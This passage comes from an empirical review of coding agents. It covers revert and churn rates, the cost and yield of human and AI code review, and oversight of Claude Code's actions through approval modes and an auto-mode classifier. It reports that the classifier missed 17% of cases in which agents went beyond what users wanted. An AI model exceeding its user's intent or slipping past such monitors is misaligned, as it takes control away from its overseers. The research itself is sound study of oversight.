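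### From merge rate to net hours

In the example from the net-hours account, a task takes four hours by hand, and each agent run takes 1.8 hours of human work. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the acceptance rate therefore saves the team another 0.4 hours per task. At 50% acceptance, close to the 2025 rate for the four agents other than Codex, the team saves 0.2 hours per task. At 90%, it saves 1.8 hours.

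That calculation works only if acceptance means someone judged the change worth having. Suppose the team accepts 70% of runs after review and saves 1.0 hour per task, then starts merging everything unread. Its merge rate rises to 100% and its review time, R, falls from 0.9 hours to zero. If the time spent on later repairs, F, stayed at 0.3 hours, the calculated saving would rise to 3.1 hours per task.

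But a reviewer would have rejected 30% of the changes that are now merged. The team is worse off if F rises by more than 2.1 hours per run, which is 7 hours per bad change if all the extra repair comes from those changes. Rewriting the change by hand takes four of those hours, which leaves three to notice the fault, trace it and clean up after it. The merge rate is 100% whether a bad change takes one hour to repair or a hundred, so the team can tell whether it gained only from records made after the merge.

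## Defects, reverts and rework after merging

To estimate how much repair work bad changes cause after merging, researchers search a project's history for reverts, edits to recently merged lines, and bug fixes. These are easier to count than F, the hours spent on repair.

### Reverts within 90 days

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. For each of 26,283 merged changes, Kraishan found the file it edited most and collected the commits to that file over the next 90 days. Kraishan appears to count a change as reverted if any of those commit messages looks like a revert.

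| Author | Merged changes | Reverted | Odds relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain. Claude Code's sample is so small that its true odds could be anywhere from 40% below the human level to 36% above it.

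Nobody assigned the tasks at random, so Devin's users may have given it riskier work than Codex's users did. The human and agent changes also come from different mixes of projects. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, but the revert figures cover more than 23,000 merged agent changes, so more than half of those changes come from projects with no human changes in the sample. If these projects are less active, their files receive fewer commits of every kind, including reverts, which would make the agents look better than they are. The models behind all five agents also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

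### Why revert rates differ forty-fold

*Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) reports much lower rates. Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells AI code review, and used data on about 918,000 pull requests that Greptile's customers merged between March 15 and April 14, 2026. Those customers reverted 2.72 of every 1,000 human changes. Kraishan's human rate, 115 per 1,000, is 42 times as high. Better models can't explain a gap in the human figures, so most of it must come from differences in the projects and in how the studies counted.

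Gupta counted a revert only if its branch had the name that GitHub's revert button creates. That name includes the number of the original pull request, so each match identifies the change that somebody undid. The method misses reverts that developers make from the command line and faulty code that they rewrite without reverting it. The figures also cover only one month, so they probably leave out many faults that take longer to surface.

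Kraishan's method also misses quiet rewrites, but it can count a revert of somebody else's change. Suppose a file receives 30 commits in 90 days, and one commit in 250 is a revert. The chance that at least one of the 30 is a revert is 11%, although any particular change has only about a 0.4% chance of being reverted. Most files receive fewer commits than that, so this probably explains only part of the gap. The true revert rate is likely to lie between the two figures.

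The ranking of the agents is more consistent than their rates. In Gupta's data, customers reverted 1.19 of every 1,000 changes by Codex, 1.80 by Claude, 3.41 by Cursor's background agent and 3.50 by Devin. Codex again ranks best and Devin worst. But Devin's rate is based on only 39 reverts, about nine more than the human rate would produce, and chance could explain the excess. Codex had 31 reverts where the human rate would produce 71, a shortfall that is much harder to attribute to chance.

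Gupta also compared agent-written and other changes by the same developers, which removes some of the differences between people and projects. The agent-written changes were somewhat larger, with a median of 171 lines against 143. Among single-file changes, the developers reverted 3.36 per 1,000 agent-written changes and 2.99 per 1,000 others. Among changes to more than ten files, the rates were 2.57 and 3.57. Developers may still write the riskiest changes by hand, as Gupta acknowledges, and some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace.

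### From a revert rate to hours

To convert these rates into hours, a team needs the average cost of a revert, which neither source measures. Suppose it is six hours: two to notice the fault, trace it and undo the change, and four to write the change again. In Kraishan's data, Devin's revert rate is 3 percentage points above the human rate. The expected extra cost is

(0.145 − 0.115) × 6 hours = 0.18 hours

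or about 11 minutes per merged change. The same calculation gives very different answers for the two sources:

| Source | Agent | Revert rate minus human rate | Expected extra time per merged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Devin | +3.0 points | +11 minutes |
| Kraishan | Codex | −5.4 points | −19 minutes |
| Gupta | Devin | +0.08 points | +17 seconds |
| Gupta | Codex | −0.15 points | −33 seconds |

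If the team merges 70% of its runs, 11 minutes per merged change is about 8 minutes per run. That would reduce the one-hour saving in the net-hours example by about an eighth, while 17 seconds would make no practical difference.

The choice of revert rate matters just as much when a team considers adding a checkpoint. Suppose a new check takes half an hour per change and would prevent every revert of a human-written change. At Kraishan's rate of 11.5%, the check saves time overall if a revert takes up more than 4.3 hours. At Gupta's rate, a revert would have to take up more than 184 hours. A team should therefore count its own reverts, and trace each one to the change it undoes, before using a published rate in the break-even rule.

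The six hours also cover only ordinary reverts, not the rare disasters that can dominate the average loss.

### How long merged code lasts

Reverts are rare, so researchers also measure churn, the rewriting or deletion of code soon after a merge. The results conflict.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, examined pull requests from June to August 2025. They took 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from people, and checked the code three days, one week and three weeks later. At each check, human commits were more likely to have all their added lines intact, but the differences were small. For the largest difference, if one human commit and one agent commit were picked at random, the human commit would have kept more of its lines 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit would.

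Popescu and colleagues also found higher churn for agents, most clearly for Claude Code. Their measure counts new lines in the same files as well as rewritten ones, so a young project that is growing quickly has high churn even if its code is sound. Agents may work in such projects more often than humans do. About 75% of the Codex pull requests in the full dataset were in repositories with no stars, compared with 41% of the human ones. Balancing the samples by popularity reduced this problem, but the study still compared commits from different projects.

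Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, report that 7.3% of the functions and classes added by agents were later removed, against 4.1% of those added by people. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Some of the removals may have happened during review, before merging, because Pham and Ghaleb count from the commit that introduced the code. They suggest that agents' code is removed sooner partly because agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly.

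Kraishan found that no agent had a significantly higher churn rate than people. The study measures churn as the number of later commits to the main file per 100 lines of the original change. Claude Code's median was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this gap comes from the size of the changes, because the same number of later commits gives a larger change a lower rate. The median Claude Code pull request had 495 changed lines and the median human one had 52. At those medians, a Claude Code pull request would have roughly two and a half later commits and a human one just under three.

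Comparing code within the same projects avoids some of these problems. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. At any given time after merging, a surviving line of agent code was 17% less likely to change than a surviving human line. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. In the first two weeks, 12.0% of Devin's lines changed, compared with 9.6% of human lines and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents.

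The 17% figure gives every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally, a few huge changes dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The choice of files also affects the result. About a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents' lines, were in folders for third-party code or generated files, which projects often replace whole. Including them raises the share of changed human lines from 30% to 50%, which would make human code look short-lived.

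A later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), varied nine such choices across 88 analyses of the same data. Code from the four agents other than Devin, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in almost every analysis, though by varying amounts, whereas the result for Devin depended on the choices. When every line counted as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. After the researchers allowed for lines in one repository changing together, as when a single commit reformats a thousand lines, only three analyses found this, which is no more than expected by chance.

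They also applied the designs of five published studies to their data, including those of Kraishan and of Popescu and colleagues. Each design gave a different result when they changed one part of the method. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that teams rewrite agent code sooner than human code.

Even a perfect measure of code survival would be a poor guide to F. Developers often change working code to make it do more, and a faulty function can survive for years if nobody uses it or dares to change it.

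### Bug fixes

Counting only bug fixes gives a closer measure of the work that faults create. *Who Finishes the Job?* looks for fixes made in another pull request within 30 days of a merge. The researchers found later fixes that touched the same file, then had human readers and an AI judge decide whether each one repaired the original change.

| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Followed by a fix to the same file | 20.9% | 14.7% |
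| Followed by a fix to the change itself | 3.7% | 2.3% |

Most later fixes to the same file repaired something other than the merged change, so counting them all would overstate the repair rate about six-fold. Within the same repositories, agent merges had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week.

The same agent opened 70% of the pull requests that fixed agent merges. This would reduce the time people spend on repairs, since a developer who asks an agent for a fix only has to make the request and review the result. But the search covered only pull requests in the dataset, which includes just a sample of those by people, so it probably missed more fixes by people than by agents. That would inflate the agents' share of the fixes, and it could also exaggerate the difference between agent and human merges, because agents fix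 their own work more often than they fix people's.

The extra fixes add little human time. If each takes two hours, 1.3 extra fixes per 100 merges add about a minute and a half per merge.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, there was no significant difference in how soon agent and human lines changed. But agent lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, with a wide confidence interval of 5% to 112%. Within 180 days of merging, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. People made more than half of those fixes to agent code.

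The corrective result depends on sorting commits by purpose, mainly from their messages, which is easy to get wrong. In one version of their analysis, Rahman and colleagues identified security work by searching for "auth", which also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This mistake raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agent code from about 4% to 30%. When they later applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the corrective result depended on which classifier they used. Agents also make nearly half of the changes to agent code, and they may label routine edits as fixes more readily than people do.

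Xia and Miller also compared months and found that when the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were 8% higher. If 20% of commits are normally corrective, that means a rise to about 21.3%. The odds rose by about 9% for commits made by people, so the increase did not come only from agents fixing their own code. This is a correlation, and projects already having trouble might have turned to agents for help.

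None of these studies records debugging time or failures in live services. A bug-fix commit can correct a misspelled label or a fault that took three days to find, so a 49% higher rate of corrective changes doesn't mean 49% more repair time.

### Security warnings

A security smell is a pattern in code that often goes with a vulnerability, such as a password written into the program. Kraishan searched 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of smell and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its changes were much larger and so contained more code that could match. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

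Xia and Miller scanned code with Semgrep, a tool that checks it against security rules. They got 14% more findings per line for agents' commits than for human ones, and 51% more of the most severe kind. Their data are newer than the other team's and cover different projects, and the two scans check for different things, so both results can be right. Neither team checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

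In Gupta's data, Devin had the highest revert rate, although Greptile's AI reviewer flagged fewer critical problems per line in its work than in any other contributor's. Gupta suggests that Devin sometimes completes the wrong task. A scan of the code could miss this, because the code could be secure and free of bugs and the team would still have to remove it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

A bad change may also slow later work, because developers take longer to add features to code that is hard to follow. Researchers have to watch a whole project over months to detect this slowdown.

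*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that did not. If output rises by 40% among adopters and by 10% in the other group, the estimated effect of the tool is an increase of about 27% (1.40 / 1.10 ≈ 1.27).

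| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |

The gain in speed lasted two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the gain in commits fell to 15%, and after that neither lines nor commits were significantly higher than expected. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

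Total warnings and complexity both grow as a project gets bigger, so part of the increase reflects the extra code. After allowing for size and pace of work, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but increased complexity by 9%, making the code somewhat harder to follow.

The added complexity probably slowed the projects, but not by enough to explain the lost gain. In the researchers' model, a 42% rise in complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about a fifth, which is far too little to cancel a three-fold gain. The researchers think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings file. If people gave up the tool, the average is less informative about teams that kept using it.

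The study also covers early tools, since many of the projects adopted Cursor before it made its agent the default in February 2025. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results don't compare Cursor with working by hand. Lines added measure output rather than hours. Still, a team that judged Cursor by its first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting gain, and an equally short trial of a newer agent could be misleading in the same way.

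### Merged code and unreviewed code

Nearly all the code in these studies passed some kind of check before it was merged, but the records often don't show how thorough the check was. Greptile's AI reviewer had reviewed every pull request in Gupta's data. In Kraishan's data, only 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's have a review record. In Popescu and colleagues' data, the median time to merge for merged Codex pull requests was half a minute, too short for anyone to read much of the code on GitHub, though the developer may have read it beforehand. The results therefore cover a mixture of carefully reviewed, quickly approved and unread code.

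Xia and Miller come closest to separating them. They compared projects by the share of all pull requests merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests, lines written by agents were changed about 6% sooner relative to lines written by humans, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 12%. The measure counts every kind of edit, including new features, so this isn't a 6% rise in faults. Projects that skip reviews may also have weaker tests or move faster. The six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

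A team can't use these figures to estimate the harm from ending code review. Without review, it would begin to merge the changes that its reviewers now reject or send back. Every rate in these studies excludes the faults in such changes, because those faults never reached the main code.

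## What human code review costs and catches

To count the faults that reviewers stop before a merge, and the hours it takes to find them, researchers have to study review itself.

### Hours spent and bugs found

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, reports that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week, reviewing colleagues' code. That figure comes from research that predates coding agents. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. They invited only people who had recently commented in a repository, so the difference doesn't prove that review now takes more time.

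Monperrus cites a 2013 study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, in which most review comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent rather than reports of bugs. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded in 2015 that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", by which they meant deep errors of logic.

A newer dataset allows a rough count of how often review discussions lead to bug fixes. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched the review discussions of 106 popular open-source projects for real bugs on which to test AI reviewers. After removing bot comments, very short comments and the like, they sampled 8,639 discussions and had an AI model identify those in which a reviewer had pointed out a bug that the author then fixed. That left 865, or 10%.

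That sample came from about 472,000 discussions. The projects had about 305,000 merged pull requests with at least one review comment, including those whose comments the filters removed. If 10% of the discussions concerned a bug, reviewers caught about one bug for every six or seven of these pull requests. If each review took half an hour, reviewers spent a little over three hours reading for each bug they caught. Counting only the bugs caught, these reviews would save time overall if the average bug took at least that much longer to fix after the merge than before it. The true reading time per bug could be higher, because people also read changes on which they left no comment, or lower, because the strict filter may have dropped some real bugs.

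Yang and colleagues cite research in which greater participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. Teams that take review seriously may also test more, so review may not explain all of the difference. They also cite evidence that a smaller proportion of review comments are useful when changes are larger, which matters because agents' pull requests are often larger than people's.

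### Three times as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
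|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

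Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, you would expect reverts or bug fixes to rise. But AI review was spreading and models were improving over the same months, and neither measure captures failures in live services or code that has become harder to maintain. He and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, so a gradual decline is still possible.

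### Do reviewers get used to approving?

Heavy workloads are one reason reviewers approve without comment, and habit could be another. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in popular open-source projects.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
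|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The other reviews left comments without approving the change or requesting a revision. The tenths pool everyone's reviews, so a few very active reviewers can shift the results. Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, partly because each half covers a longer period. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28% approved less often.

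The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Because this includes waiting time, the increase probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading. If so, review was causing longer delays while reviewers may have been looking less closely.

The main rival explanation is that the agents, which their makers updated during 2025, earned more approvals by writing better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, but they think habituation fits the data better because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. That is weak evidence, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

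In models fitted separately for each reviewer, the number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did. But for any one reviewer, the number of past reviews rises with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating their effects.

The comparison with human-written code is more informative. Approvals of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming lenient toward everyone. But better agents would produce the same pattern.

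*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories and compared them with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

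Yu and colleagues compared agent code with human code in the same projects, so their result could reflect better agents, but not growing leniency toward all code. Awan compared projects with and without agents, which removes trends that affect both. If that comparison combines reviews of agent code with reviews of human code, it can miss a change in how people treat agent code in particular. Developers in the comparison projects may also have used AI tools that left no trace.

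The two studies conflict on human-written code. Approvals fell in one, while reviews became more permissive in the other's comparison projects. One possible reason is that projects with agents gave the easy tasks to the agents and the hard ones to people. Neither study shows how many faults reviewers missed. Researchers could measure this by planting the same known faults in a reviewer's early and late reviews.

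Developers who review agent code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with other approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most agent code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers.

### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 survey responses. More than three times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews was difficult. Fifty-six percent found it harder than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Forty-nine percent said code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of the pressure from code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

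Of the respondents asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, and those who used it more often did not report less difficulty.

AI review could save time despite this result, because reviewers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it and may still be behind afterwards. The comparison group was also small and probably unusual, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review. But a company can't assume that AI reviewers alone will clear its queue.

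Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies that they had used or seen used:

| Remedy | Used it or seen it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
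| A change must be ready, for example by passing its build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

The best-rated remedies take effect before a reviewer opens the change. In a separate question about AI tools, running an AI review before the human one also ranked first. The last column is biased toward common remedies because people could choose only from those they knew. Training was rare, but most people who had seen it put it in their top two.

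These are opinions about what helps, and nobody measured the hours. In the net-hours formula, a review by the author moves time from R, the reviewer's hours, to S, the hours spent instructing and preparing. It saves time overall if the author spots problems faster than a colleague would, which seems likely for things like an unwanted file or a missing explanation. It saves much less if the author has to learn code that the reviewer already knows.

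### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus concludes that agents should review most changes instead of people. The argument has four premises:

- Agents can do everything that review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people.
- Human review of agent code gives no real assurance, because the code looks plausible and a person reading it is unlikely to see the subtle errors.
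- Human review can't keep pace with the amount of code that agents write.
- For routine changes, mandatory human review therefore costs more than it is worth.

People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for. Monperrus draws on existing research and adds no new data.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

AI reviewers are already common. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that its AI reviewer covers over 90% of the company's pull requests.

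Yang and colleagues tested how well AI code review tools find bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 open-source changes, the best tool, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered only after the merge. About five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, from a tool using Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

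The AI reviewer thus found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had slipped into the main code, and missed a fifth of those that people caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes with 50 serious faults, a human reviewer finds 15. If an AI reviewer has already found 80% of those, the person adds three. Catching those three saves about 36 minutes per change if an escaped fault takes 200 hours to deal with, and less than two minutes if it takes 10. A half-hour review would save slightly more time than it takes in the first case and would lose time in the second.

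That calculation assumes that somebody acts on the AI's comments and that serious faults are as easy to find as the bugs in the test. Results also vary widely between tests. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%. The two tests used different bugs, AI systems and scoring methods, so neither score will necessarily hold for a particular team. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test from their own past bugs.

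These detection rates also leave out false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers sometimes find errors in correct code, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse. Someone has to check each false alarm, or an agent changes code that already worked. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

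### Shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook its own mistakes when it reviews a change, and suggests using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%.

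The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair also missed 43% of the errors. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, so this problem may persist as models improve.

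A reviewer that can edit the code may also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code written by Codex, repairing 26 failed solutions and breaking 5 that worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, it repaired 3 and broke 13.

The software that runs an AI review can fail too. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that an earlier version of their tool would count a review as complete even if the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. They fixed the fault, but a team that relies on an AI approval still has to check that the reviewer received the change. Planting faults in the code would test for this as well as for human inattention.

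### Assurance, pace and knowledge

Some evidence suggests that human approval often gives little assurance. Approvals without comment were common at the company He and colleagues studied, and 35% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that at least half the time their review was less thorough than they wanted. But people can tell good agent code from bad when they read it carefully. The maintainers in METR's study, for instance, would have rejected about half of the agent changes that passed the tests. The evidence against hurried review is therefore stronger than the evidence against human review in general.

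The claim about pace is largely right for the company in He and colleagues' study, but the problem isn't evenly spread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of pull requests had review rates below 30%. In those organizations, limiting a few accounts might relieve reviewers more than a new policy for everyone.

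Monperrus argues that agents can explain a change on demand better than a busy colleague can. Newman and colleagues' respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee still called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". The loss in teaching was clearer, as 62% said their review exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before. That weakens the case for keeping review as a form of training, but it doesn't show that an agent's explanations would replace what people have lost.

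### Ending review only where the risk is low

Meta has tried a limited version of what Monperrus proposes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has merged more than 331,000 changes after automated review, some of them written by people. A change from the company's in-house coding agent qualifies only if that type of job has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. A risk score must also place the change in the safest half of all changes, or the safest fifth if the type of job lacks a strong record. An AI reviewer must then be highly confident that every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code.

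At Meta, automatically reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Those ratios don't measure how well automated review works, because the system selects changes that are already unlikely to fail. Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and counting the problems they find.

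The risk score may be the more useful result for other companies. In the example Adams and colleagues give, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that lead to an incident. This makes a flagged change more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. With a score that good, an hour of human review prevents many more incidents when spent on flagged changes, provided that reviewers can spot the faults in them.

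Accountability is harder to limit to risky changes. Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project and OWASP, a software security organization, call for human review of every pull request, partly so that a person remains responsible. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it becomes responsible for it without having checked it. The developer who launched the agent could be responsible instead, if required to read the change and be able to explain it. That would take the developer some time on every change, including those that now merge unread.

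## Approving an agent's actions while it works

Code review before a merge can't undo damage that an agent does during its run, such as deleting a live database. To prevent such damage, a developer has to control the agent's actions as they happen. This time counts toward W, the hours spent watching the agent and answering its prompts.

### From approving everything to approving nothing

Most of the public data on approvals comes from Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as having several modes:

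| Mode | What the developer approves | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | most file edits, shell commands and network requests | mainly reading and searching |
| Plan | the plan | whatever the developer allows when approving it |
| Auto | little, unless a rule requires it | actions that an automatic classifier lets through |
| Bypass | almost nothing | almost everything |

Some settings fall in between. One mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder but still requires approval for most other actions. A developer can also approve particular commands in advance, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

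Many users eventually turn off some approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without a classifier, many users would therefore have no check on the agent's actions.

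Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands and web requests. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks anything it flags. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to approve actions by hand again.

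In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In a run of 250 harmless actions, that is about one false alarm instead of 21. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

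Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It later claimed that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but that claim concerns typical users, so both statements can be true if few people approve actions carefully.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

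Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise because developers who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct an agent by refusing its next action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

The shift to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with approval prompts and at another without them, and sessions in both modes have equally many turns. People would then have to interrupt 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. A gap that wide is possible, but other differences between new and experienced users probably contributed.

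The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have given the agent harder tasks, on which interruptions are more common.

Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than preventing damage. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users' higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. The data also don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt.

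Developers give different accounts of how closely they watch an agent while it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But most of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said they rarely monitored an agent in real time. They planned with it beforehand and reviewed the result afterwards. These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. The interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

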